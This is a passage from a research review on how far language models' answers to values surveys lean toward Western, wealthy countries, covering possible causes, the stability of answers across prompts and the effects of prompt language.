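Wightman and colleagues checked whether Sweden came out ahead only because more of its people are educated, well off and secular. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 social characteristics, and the differences between countries barely changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Country alone explained at least as much of the variation in individual scores as all 15 characteristics together, and the two combined explained considerably more than either.

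This is good evidence that the lean persisted across several generations of models and isn't just a preference for educated people's views. However, the survey has almost no respondents outside Europe, so it cannot show how far the newest models' values are from those of people in Egypt or India. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) used the World and European Values surveys, which include countries outside Europe, and again found the closest match with WEIRD countries, though they tested only one model.

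A high alignment score in the European study doesn't necessarily mean shared opinions, either. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model had the highest overall scores, at 0.745 and 0.708, but both tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

### Which questions carry the lean

The lean is most consistent on sexuality and tolerance. All five models that Tao and colleagues studied leaned toward the self-expression end of the map, where people are more accepting of homosexuality, foreigners and gender equality. In the European study, most models either refused to answer questions about gay rights and gender equality or answered in favour of equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suspect that these questions explain part of the poor match with religious respondents.

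The models differ more on religion, authority and abortion, which belong to the map's vertical axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave rather secular answers, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average. A localized model for a religious country may therefore start from very different positions on these topics, depending on its base model.

Questions about trust in institutions also contribute to the Western lean. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered "quite a lot" when asked about confidence in bodies such as the police, as did 60% of Germans but only 31% of Libyans. It gave the same answer about bodies such as the World Health Organization, as did 50% of Canadians and 24% of Moroccans. A Libyan who distrusts the police may have the same values as a German but worse police, so the model's answer is weak evidence of which of them it resembles morally.

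Zhou and colleagues found these items by looking for questions that the models answered similarly to people in WEIRD countries. Their formula also gives a high score to questions on which the models agree with nearly everybody, so their list of themes (morality, governance, social trust, immigration and security) is only a rough guide to where the models lean Western. Comparisons on individual questions are more informative. For instance, GPT-3.5 answered that it is "never justified" for a man to beat his wife, as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of Tajiks.

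On other questions, the models don't resemble the West either. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. It gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, the model mostly answered that it depends on the situation. It almost never chose "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose.

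A model's mistakes about a country are not always in the liberal, secular direction. Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, asked open models 209 WVS questions and named a country in each prompt. For Japan, the chat version of Llama 2 70B gave a 62% probability to religion being important in life, while 64% of Japanese respondents said it was not. For Australia, it leaned toward agreeing that immigration increases the risk of terrorism, while 69% of Australians disagreed. Because the prompts named a country, these answers show poor predictions about Japan and Australia more than the model's default position.

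### What "Western" means here

"Western" describes the lean only roughly. Uruguay was among the closest matches in *Which Humans?*, and the Anthropic model was close to some South American countries. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 Instruct also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well when it answered as people from those places.

Wealth may matter more than geography. Qi and colleagues tested all five WEIRD traits in one regression, and national income was the strongest predictor of how well the model matched a country, ahead of being Western. Education, industry and democracy were not significant predictors. Atari and colleagues likewise found that a country's similarity to GPT correlated at 0.85 with GDP per person. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, income was among the weaker dimensions and political rights the strongest. Rich countries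 also tend to be educated and democratic, and these effects are hard to separate with about 65 countries. The studies also used different questions and measures, so the disagreement is not surprising.

A more basic problem is that a model can lean Western without resembling a Western population. The country nearest to GPT-4 on the map was Australia, but at a distance of 0.86, more than four times GPT-4o's distance from Finland. Atari and colleagues reduced their data to the 20 components that captured the most variation. GPT was among the WEIRD countries on the first two components but an outlier from all human populations on the third and fourth.

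A model can be further along the self-expression axis than any real country, because a national average combines the answers of people who disagree. If 70% of a country's respondents say that most people can be trusted, the country's average is 70% of the way along that item, while a model that always gives that answer is at the very end. If the model also always gives the self-expression answer about homosexuality and petitions, its position can be more extreme than Sweden's.

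This makes localized models harder to test. Suppose an Indian developer starts from such a model and local training makes its answers less extreme. The model moves closer to India, but also to Sweden. A smaller distance from the home country is therefore weak evidence of local values unless the distance from other countries has shrunk less.

### Possible causes

The most common explanation is that models learn from text written mostly in English by people in rich countries. Durmus and colleagues say that most of their model's pretraining data was in English. Kim and Baek found that Yi, a model trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese, matched non-Western countries better than most open models did. Llama 3, with over 5% of its training data in more than 30 non-English languages, matched Asian countries better than Llama 2. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons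 are only suggestive.

Qi and colleagues tried to test the explanation more directly, using internet statistics as a stand-in for each country's share of the training data. If the number of writers were decisive, the models should best match the countries with the most internet users, but the researchers found no such correlation. The percentage of people online did not explain the bias either. A rating of internet freedom, which covers access, censorship and users' rights, explained part of it, but most of the effect of wealth remained. The rating may also reflect where companies recruit the people who judge their models' answers.

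Other correlations point the same way but are no stronger evidence. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had ten models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 20 countries. Alignment correlated strongly with a country's share of web content. However, they estimated that share from the country's main language, which credits the United States with all English text. The United States was also so far ahead on both measures that it may account for much of the correlation. *Implicit bias in digital health* (2025) offers more direct support, reporting that models represented the health attitudes of internet users better than those of people offline. But in the European study, people who spent the least time online were among the best represented, along with those who spent the most, which the text explanation doesn't predict.

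If training text is the main cause, a localized model should differ more from general models the more local text it is trained on. A model pretrained from scratch on local text should differ most, one with continued pretraining less, and a lightly fine-tuned one least. Text from a heavily censored internet might bring the model closer to what people there are allowed to publish than to what they tell an interviewer.

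Human feedback is the second possible cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Most of the people who judged the Anthropic model's answers were North Americans. Tao and colleagues suggest that RLHF, which OpenAI used in developing GPT-3.5-turbo but not GPT-3, may have contributed to the newer model's more secular answers. But GPT-3 already leaned toward self-expression without RLHF. Durmus and colleagues compared versions of their model with different amounts of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled. Their comparison is the closest to an experiment among these studies, and it is evidence against feedback as the main cause, at least for that model.

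Kim and Baek found that chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi matched human answers much better than the versions without chat training. But better agreement with people in general doesn't establish a Western lean, and chat training may simply have taught the models to answer survey questions properly. If feedback does affect the values a model expresses, a developer could change them cheaply by hiring local judges, and a model pretrained entirely on Thai text could acquire American preferences from an imported collection of judgements.

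Safety training overlaps with feedback but has narrower goals, such as avoiding hateful or discriminatory answers. Anthropic trained its model partly on written principles. Some drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but it still leaned Western. Safety training would produce refusals and pro-equality answers like those in the European study, but none of these studies compared the same model with and without it.

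Zhou and colleagues also had three models judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration. They counted violations in 11.9% of GPT-4's answers and 15.6% of BLOOM's, and concluded that less WEIRD models are more likely to violate human rights. The pattern is weak because GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, had a rate of 13.9%, almost the same as Qwen's 14.0%. The three judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, whose own answers were among those being judged.

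If safety training is the main cause, a localized model that keeps that training should remain close to Western opinion on homosexuality and women's rights, even when local text changes its answers on religion or the economy. Some developers may want this. A model that reproduced the Tajik answers on wife-beating would match Tajik opinion more closely, but most people who ask for local values do not mean that.

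The last possible explanation is that models pick up the Western lean from text written by other models, which developers often use for training because it is cheaper than paying people to write examples. Kim and Baek found that Phi-3, a small Microsoft model trained partly on such synthetic text, matched human answers better than the larger Llama 3 8B. They guess that bigger models wrote the text and passed on some of their cultural knowledge. Training on synthetic text could also help explain why models from different countries answer alike, including the Chinese models in which *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports American values. Shared web text could also explain the similarity.

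Copying makes the most specific prediction of the four. A localized model trained on GPT's answers should share GPT's peculiarities, including positions that no population holds, even if every training example is in the local language. A researcher could check whether the two models give the same unusual answers to questions like the one about democracy and the economy. Similar answers on questions where GPT already agrees with most Europeans would be much weaker evidence of copying.

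## How stable the measured values are

All these comparisons assume that a model would give much the same answers if a researcher repeated the survey or changed an unimportant detail of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this assumption for the cultural map by asking twelve models its ten questions and comparing the variation within each model's answers to the differences between models.

### Twelve models on the cultural map

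Nine of the twelve models are small open ones with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They include Mistral 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and AceGPT-7B, an Arabic model from Saudi and Chinese institutions. The other three are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the prompts were in English, even for the Chinese and Arabic models.

Each model answered every question under 30 system prompts, which are instructions given before the question. The prompts combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen", with three tones. Neutral prompts only introduced the question, friendly ones added phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and combative ones asked for a direct answer. Nguyen and Ahmad also ran one neutral prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random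 choices.

From these answers they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) for each model m and question q:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the ten seeds, and σ_prompt is their standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. When the ratio is above 1, a single run of the question can't reliably distinguish the model from the average of the group.

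Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 model–question pairs. It was above 1 in 49 of them (42%) and above 2 in 14, and the median was 0.87. The table shows the results for each question, from most to least reliable.

| Question | Median NSR | Share of models above 1 | Spread between models (σ_culture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities in children | 0.00 | 25% | 0.36 |
| Respect for authority | 0.42 | 33% | 0.59 |
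| Homosexuality | 0.57 | 27% | 2.16 |
| Petitions | 0.81 | 50% | 0.54 |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 33% | 0.59 |
| God | 0.95 | 42% | 1.90 |
| Trust | 0.96 | 42% | 0.44 |
| National pride | 1.05 | 64% | 0.70 |
| Aims for the country | 1.18 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Abortion | 1.38 | 55% | 1.46 |

A question can have a low median even when some models' ratings vary a lot. The median for homosexuality is low partly because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B gave it the highest rating, 10, whenever they answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, changed its rating under 25 of the 29 other prompts.

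Tao and colleagues' finding that models lean toward self-expression held up well. With neutral prompts, all ten models that could be placed on the map were in its self-expression half, and their average position was close to that of the earlier GPT models. Prompts in the other two tones moved models further in that direction on average.

Exact positions were much less stable. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Mistral's shift was the largest, and it rests on incomplete data. The model gave a usable answer about abortion for only 18 of the 30 prompts, so at most 18 can have produced a position.

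### Models that decline to answer

The other two models have no position on the map because each left at least one question unanswered. Llama 3.1-8B declined to rate homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B did the same for national pride. This limits what the map can show about localized models, since AceGPT was the only Arabic model in the group.

Nguyen and Ahmad call these refusals categorical and attribute them to safety training, which teaches models to avoid contested topics. This explanation fits Llama but is less convincing for AceGPT. The open models received the 30 prompts at temperature 0, but AceGPT rated its national pride in five of ten runs of one prompt at temperature 1. It also gave usable answers about its happiness under only six of the 30 prompts, though happiness is hardly a contested topic. The three questions it answered least often concern the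 respondent's own nationality, faith and happiness, so it may have refused because they treat it as a person. But it answered the equally personal question about petitions under all 30 prompts. The study also groups refusals with replies that the researchers' software couldn't read, so some of AceGPT's missing answers may not have been refusals.

As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a middle value for AceGPT's missing answer on national pride. This put the model at about (0.5, 1.5), nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They don't endorse the result, and it is weak evidence about AceGPT's values because many of its other answers were missing too.

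Leaving out the unanswered questions is no better, because models are most likely to decline questions on which countries differ most. Suppose that people in country A rate homosexuality 2 out of 10 and their satisfaction with life 6, while people in country B answer 9 and 7. A model that would answer 9 and 6 is 7 points from A in total and 1 point from B. If it declines to rate homosexuality and the researcher drops that question, the model is 0 points from A and 1 point from B, so it appears closer to A even though its full answers would be closer to B.

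*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) recorded option 3 whenever a reply was unrecognisable. When the researchers first asked for replies in Chinese, 24% of those from one Llama 2 model were unrecognisable. Replacing that many replies with the same answer would make a model look considerably more stable than it is.

Rewording a question to get more answers can also change the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God", partly because AceGPT often declined to answer the survey's own wording. The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to asking how important God is, the median fell to 0.95 and abortion became the least reliable question.

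### What a high ratio means

The ratio can be high because a model's answers are noisy or because the models agree with one another, which makes the denominator small. Abortion and homosexuality show this clearly because they have the same ten-point scale. The abortion answers were noisier, with the median model's combined noise at about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 on homosexuality. But the models also differed less on abortion. If they had differed as much as they did on homosexuality, the median ratio for abortion would have been 0.93 instead of 1.38.

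The denominator also depends on which models the researchers included. Adding one model with unusual answers would lower the ratio for every other model without making their answers more stable.

Two further kinds of data would separate noise from agreement. The first is how much human populations differ on the same question, which Nguyen and Ahmad already had for the 88 countries on their map. If a model's answers vary by 0.3 points and national averages differ by 5, the model's answers are stable enough to compare with those of countries, no matter how similar other models' answers are. The second is how models answer when told to respond as someone from a particular country. A model that rates homosexuality very differently as a Swede and as a Jordanian can clearly use the scale, so a misunderstood question would be a less likely reason for models to agree when no country is specified.

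The numerator probably overstates the noise. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations to be cautious, but independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o-mini on national pride, this would lower the ratio from 1.18 to 0.86. GPT-4o also seems to have run at its default temperature under all 30 prompts. If so, σ_prompt already includes some sampling noise, which the formula counts twice. For Claude, the numerator understates the noise, because the study used deterministic settings and recorded sampling noise as zero.

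The ratio describes a single run, while most careful studies average many. Averaging ten independent runs cuts the sampling noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of a tone that shifts every run in the same direction, so shifts between tones are a more serious problem than random variation.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1 from any claim about a model's culture. The cultural map needs all ten questions, so this would remove nine of the ten models now on it. Only Qwen2.5-3B had no question above the limit.

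Most of the models were small, which is another limit. The median ratio was 1.05 for the nine small models and 0.46 for the three large commercial ones, but three models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-4o was also noisier than the smaller model in its family, with a median of 1.14 compared with 0.00. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that GPT-4o varied its phrasing more and that their software may have misread some answers as a result, but they could not confirm this. The 42% figure is therefore a poor guide to the newest large models, or to a national model such as the 34-billion-parameter ALLAM.

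A low ratio doesn't prove that a model expresses the values of a real population either, because a model that always gives the most extreme answer is also perfectly reliable. GPT-4o-mini was among the steadiest models and also the furthest out on the map, at 6.05 on the horizontal axis.

### Format, forced choices and instructions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already tested five large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the scale and switched between asking for a number and the full text of the answer. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

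Unlike the NSR, this comparison uses a human yardstick, but it is rather harsh on the models. Neighbouring options on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so a model that moved by one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions would exceed the yardstick. National averages are naturally closer together because they combine thousands of answers. The result still matters for localized models because studies score them against the same averages.

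Khan and colleagues also tested values that models express indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in opposing styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and had the five models rate the results. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also significantly changed preferences on three dimensions, but not the same three.

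In their second test, the researchers checked whether closeness to a culture on a few topics predicts closeness on others. The models answered Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two dimensions had little in common with those based on all six. The human data showed the same pattern, so it is not unique to models. A localized model that matches its home country on religion may still differ greatly from it on authority or money.

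Khan and colleagues also tested steerability, meaning whether instructions can make a model answer like people from a named country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from human national averages as those averages were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.9. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries represent a population better than a steered model does. However, some of the gap comes from comparing single answers with averages, because one real citizen's answers would also be further from the national averages than the averages are from each other. Tao and colleagues found that country framing brought GPT-4o closer to most countries, which is compatible with this result because a model can move closer and still be far away.

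The answer options offered can also create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others, using questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues repeated a version of the test with two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

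Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined such forced choices using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and no neutral answer. When models could answer freely, even the most compliant of the ten failed to choose an option for about a quarter of the statements, and four never chose one. In a sample of the replies without a choice, 63% gave arguments for both sides and only 6% were outright refusals. Forcing a choice therefore often replaces a balanced answer, so it's hard to call the forced answer the model's own position.

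They then forced GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to choose and reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for a "view" instead of an "opinion". GPT-3.5's answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral's on 14. Each model's score moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording, so, as with the cultural map, only the general direction was stable.

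*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing work by David Rozado in which models' political leanings kept the same direction across different questionnaires. This is a fair defence of claims about direction, but it doesn't help much with localized models, because a localized model may differ only slightly from its base model and both may lean the same way.

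### Whether larger models are steadier

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about stability. They had GPT-4 write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with reworded versions and translations, and measured how much a model's answers differed between versions. Their measure is a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence for more than two distributions. It is 0 if the answers never change and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between support and opposition.

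They also tested 165 people on some of the American questions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least about as consistent as these people. Across related questions on one topic, for example, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 70B and 0.29 for people. The model was entirely consistent on women's rights, but its inconsistency on euthanasia was about 0.4, close to the maximum. People were also inconsistent on euthanasia, so inconsistency on such a topic doesn't necessarily mean a model is broken.

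Chat training seems to have made models less consistent across related questions. Llama 3 scored 0.12 without chat training. Moore and colleagues also tested a localized Japanese model built on Llama 2 70B and found it 57% more consistent in multiple-choice answers than in open-ended ones.

Model size explains part of the disagreement with Röttger and colleagues, whose paraphrase test used GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter model. It can't explain the disagreement with Khan and colleagues, because all their models were large or commercial. The kind of change matters more in that comparison, since Moore and colleagues mainly reworded and translated questions, while Khan and colleagues changed how the answers appeared.

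Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared the effects of rewording instructions and reordering answer options. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0 on factual questions and on questions about values, including WVS items. Their score is the share of prompt versions that produce the model's most common answer to a question. It averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for value questions. On value questions, the score was 0.888 when the instructions were reworded but 0.328 when the options were reordered.

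That last figure looks almost too low, because reordering also reduced the score for factual questions to 0.485. Kamal and colleagues describe matching changed labels, such as numbers in place of letters, to the original options, but they don't describe doing this for reordered options on value questions. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same answer would look inconsistent. But other work supports an effect of order. *QSTN* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which all nine models chose an option more often when it came last, though the larger models were more robust. Nguyen and Ahmad never changed the order of the options, so their ratios leave out what may be the largest source of instability.

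Shuffling the options removes this bias but can expose another problem. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models a US census survey. Once they randomised the order of the options, the models' answers were close to uniformly random, so the models seemed to represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. The same effect could distort a test of an Indian model. On the military-rule question that Agarwal and colleagues used, a model that picked among the four answers at random would have a similarity of 0.85 to India and 0.63 to the United States, if refusals are dropped. Sarvam-M scores 0.27 and 0.60. The random model would look far more Indian because Indians are more divided on the question than Americans.

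Most changes of answer are small, though. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of WVS questions, but for 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or the one next to it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) found that reordering the options changed the scores slightly but did not change the ranking of models.

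The ranking of models can change with the measurement method. Libovický compared EuroLLM, a model for European languages, with Llama 3, using two kinds of prompt and two ways of choosing words. The table shows each model's mean squared difference from American WVS respondents, where lower is closer.

| Set-up | EuroLLM | Llama 3 | Closer to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only, most likely word | 0.165 | 0.098 | Llama 3 |
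| Number only, random sampling | 0.059 | 0.073 | EuroLLM |
| Reasoning first, most likely word | 0.130 | 0.088 | Llama 3 |
| Reasoning first, random sampling | 0.125 | 0.059 | Llama 3 |

A researcher who used only the second set-up would report that the European model was closer to American opinion than the American one.

### What a comparison has to report

The noise in each model's answers matters less than the noise in the difference between them. Suppose that three prompts lead a general model to rate the importance of God as 4, 6 and 8, and a localized model as 5, 7 and 9. Each model varies by more than the gap between them, but the localized model is 1 point higher every time. A study should therefore give both models exactly the same prompts and calculate the difference for each one. If dₖ is the difference under prompt k, s its standard deviation across prompts and K the number of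 prompts, the average difference and its standard error are

d̄ = Σ dₖ / K and SE = s / √K

An interval of about two standard errors either side of d̄ should exclude zero. This is a minimum requirement, because near-identical prompts aren't independent, which makes the interval too narrow. The study should also show the difference separately for each tone, option order and answer format. If the sign changes between them, the finding reflects the prompt format. Wightman and colleagues report confidence intervals narrower than ±0.005, but they used one prompt format for all their questions, so the intervals can't account for variation between formats.

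Stability also depends on the number of samples. Libovický needed about 100 for a stable mean squared difference and several hundred for a stable Kullback–Leibler divergence, while most of the earlier studies he lists used between one and ten.

A study needs to report how many answers are missing for each model and question, counting refusals separately from unreadable replies. It can then repeat the comparison twice, replacing every missing answer first with the lowest possible answer and then with the highest. A conclusion that holds both times doesn't depend on what the missing answers would have been. The study should also report the score of a model that answers at random and the differences between human populations on the same questions.

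With so many choices of prompt, scale and formula, a researcher could easily find one combination that makes a national model appear to express local values. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their method before they collect any answers. Röttger and colleagues add that claims should be limited to the setting of the test. Under that rule, Nguyen and Ahmad's results for AceGPT apply to its answers in English and do not show how it would respond in Arabic.

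## Experiments that change the language of the prompt

People who use a model built for Arabic or Hindi speakers will mostly write to it in those languages, so its answers in English may not represent the ones they get. The prompt language matters for general models too. If GPT already answered Hindi questions much as Indians do, an Indian developer would have less reason to build a separate model to reflect local values.

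Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, three older and much smaller language models, in 13 languages, according to the summary in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They rewrote questions from Hofstede's survey and the WVS as statements with a missing word and let each model fill it in, for example with "important" or "unimportant". The answers differed between languages, but the differences didn't match those between the languages' speakers.

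Durmus and colleagues similarly found that translating their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring their model's answers consistently closer to the opinions of those languages' speakers. But Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, concluded that the prompt language can steer models toward a country's opinions more effectively than existing methods.

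### The design

In these experiments, researchers ask the same model the same survey questions in two or more languages. Many also use country framing, which gives four versions of each question. For the Netherlands, these would be the question in English and in Dutch, each with and without an instruction to answer as a Dutch person.

The English version without a country is the baseline. Comparing it with the Dutch version shows the effect of language alone, and adding the country instruction in English shows the effect of framing alone. The Dutch version with the instruction shows whether the two work better together.

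Each comparison can measure either how much the model's answers change or how well they match the answers of people from a given culture. Asking in Dutch might change the answers a lot without bringing them closer to those of Dutch people, or it might bring them as close to Brazilians' answers as to Dutch people's.

### What else changes with the language

Translation is the most obvious complication, because a reworded question can change the answer even within one language. Researchers can reduce the problem by using the official WVS questionnaires, so that the model and the respondents read the same words. Liu and colleagues used the official questions, and checked GPT-4's translations of the instructions. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also used official translations where they existed, and had native speakers correct machine translations of the rest. But official versions can differ in meaning,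 as the German and Arabic wordings of the question about casual sex do.

Models are also less capable in some languages. Rystrøm and colleagues tried several Llama and Mistral models but dropped them because they failed to follow the instructions or always answered in English. They gave each remaining model 300 prompts in each language and got between 111 and 299 usable replies per model and language.

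The effect of prompt language also depends on model size. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking in Chinese instead of English made the two smallest models worse at matching Chinese opinion and the four larger ones better. The pattern was less regular for German, where the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models matched German opinion less well than when asked in English. A small localized model could therefore do badly in its own language for reasons that have little to do with values.

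Missing answers can distort the comparison further. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's data, GPT-4 gave a valid answer to 91% of the English prompts that asked for a human perspective, but to only 36% of the Persian ones. Its Persian score therefore comes from a much smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

Finally, many languages are spoken in more than one country, so the language of a prompt may not point to a single national culture. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared Arabic answers only with those of Egyptian respondents to the WVS. Liu and colleagues compared answers to Spanish prompts with values in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, and found smaller gains there than for most other languages. They suggest that a Spanish prompt produces an average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world. This may explain part of the result but not all of it, because Korean, which few other countries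 use, helped no more than Spanish did for Argentina.

### Eleven languages, with and without a country

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran the most complete version of this experiment. They took 24 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the WVS and translated them from English into ten other languages. They gave them to ten models from American, European and Chinese companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral's large model. Each of the 63 items had four versions:

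- the local language, with no point of view specified
- the local language, with a request to answer as a human
- the local language, with a request to answer as a person from the country
- English, with a request to answer as a person from the country

The researchers dropped the first version from most of their analysis because the models kept switching between answering as people and answering as machines. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI doesn't need any.

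Language changed the answers about as much as naming a country did. To measure this, the researchers took each model's average answer for every country and divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. On the WVS questions, the result was 0.16 for language alone, 0.18 for country framing in English and 0.20 for both together. It was 0.21 for the human respondents, so the models varied nearly as much as people do.

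But their answers often varied on questions where countries differ little. Their ratings of how important it is to know about science in daily life varied across languages about twice as much as the national averages vary across countries (0.42 against 0.22). Their ratings of whether homosexuality is justifiable varied far less than the national averages (0.10 against 0.59), because the models gave high ratings in most languages.

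To see whether the changes went in the right direction, the researchers correlated a model's answers for the eleven countries with the national averages, separately for each question. An English prompt with no country would give every country the same answer, so any positive correlation comes from the language or the framing. The table shows the correlations averaged over questions and models. Hofstede's unknown constants don't affect them.

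| Prompt | WVS questions | Hofstede dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, human perspective | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, country named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, country named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

By this measure, adding the local language to country framing made the match worse. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude that most of the variation from language is unrelated to human differences and can hide the useful variation that framing produces. The averages also slightly overstate the match, because no correlation can be calculated for a model that gives the same answer in every language, so it drops out of the average for that question instead of counting as a failure.

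The results depend heavily on the topic. Language alone gave a correlation of 0.62 for casual sex and 0.55 for the importance of religion, but −0.14 for the importance of politics. The results also depend on the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average on the WVS questions rose from 0.04 with language alone to 0.43 with English framing, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.32 to 0.48.

### Which countries the answers resemble

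For each prompt, the study's other test correlates a model's answers to 23 WVS questions with each country's average answers. The English prompt with a human perspective can serve as the baseline. The table shows how well the answers to each version of the prompt matched those of its intended country, and the last row averages the ten countries.

| Country | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, country named | Local language, country named |
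|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
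| Average | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On average, the local language raised the correlation by 0.09, country framing in English raised it by 0.17, and the two together raised it by 0.19. The researchers conclude that combining them is no better than country framing in English. This is right on average, but the combination did better than English framing for five countries (Brazil, China, India, Japan and Turkey) and worse for the other five.

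India is the only country for which the local language alone did better than English framing. Testing an Indian model only in English may therefore miss something. The Egyptian figures are less reliable because interviewers in Egypt did not ask four of the 23 questions. All four were about sexual morality, on which Egyptian answers would probably have differed most from the models'.

None of the prompts removed the models' Western lean. When only the prompt's language was changed, the models' average correlation was 0.75 with Germany, 0.73 with the United States, 0.71 with the Netherlands and 0.68 with Japan. The next highest was Brazil, at 0.35. Although Japan is not a Western country, Japanese respondents' answers to these questions are close to those of Germans, Americans and the Dutch.

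The models' answers in Hindi had a correlation of 0.25 with Indians' answers and 0.67 with Germans'. When the models were told in English to answer as an Indian, the correlation was 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'. These results resemble the invented example near the start, where Model Y's answers moved toward country A's but stayed closer to country B's.

Part of the gain from local languages isn't specific to the country either. Turkish prompts raised the correlation with Turkish respondents from 0.08 to 0.28, but Arabic prompts raised it to 0.33 and Hindi prompts to 0.30. Similarly, Arabic prompts matched Indian respondents slightly better than Hindi prompts did. When the prompt named no country, the local language gave the closest match only for Egypt, the Netherlands and the United States.

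One explanation is that text in Arabic, Hindi, Persian and Turkish expresses some of the same traditional values. The human data fit this, since Egypt, Iran and Turkey form a cluster and India is not far from it. Another explanation is that the models are less certain in these languages and depart from their usual answers. The correlations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

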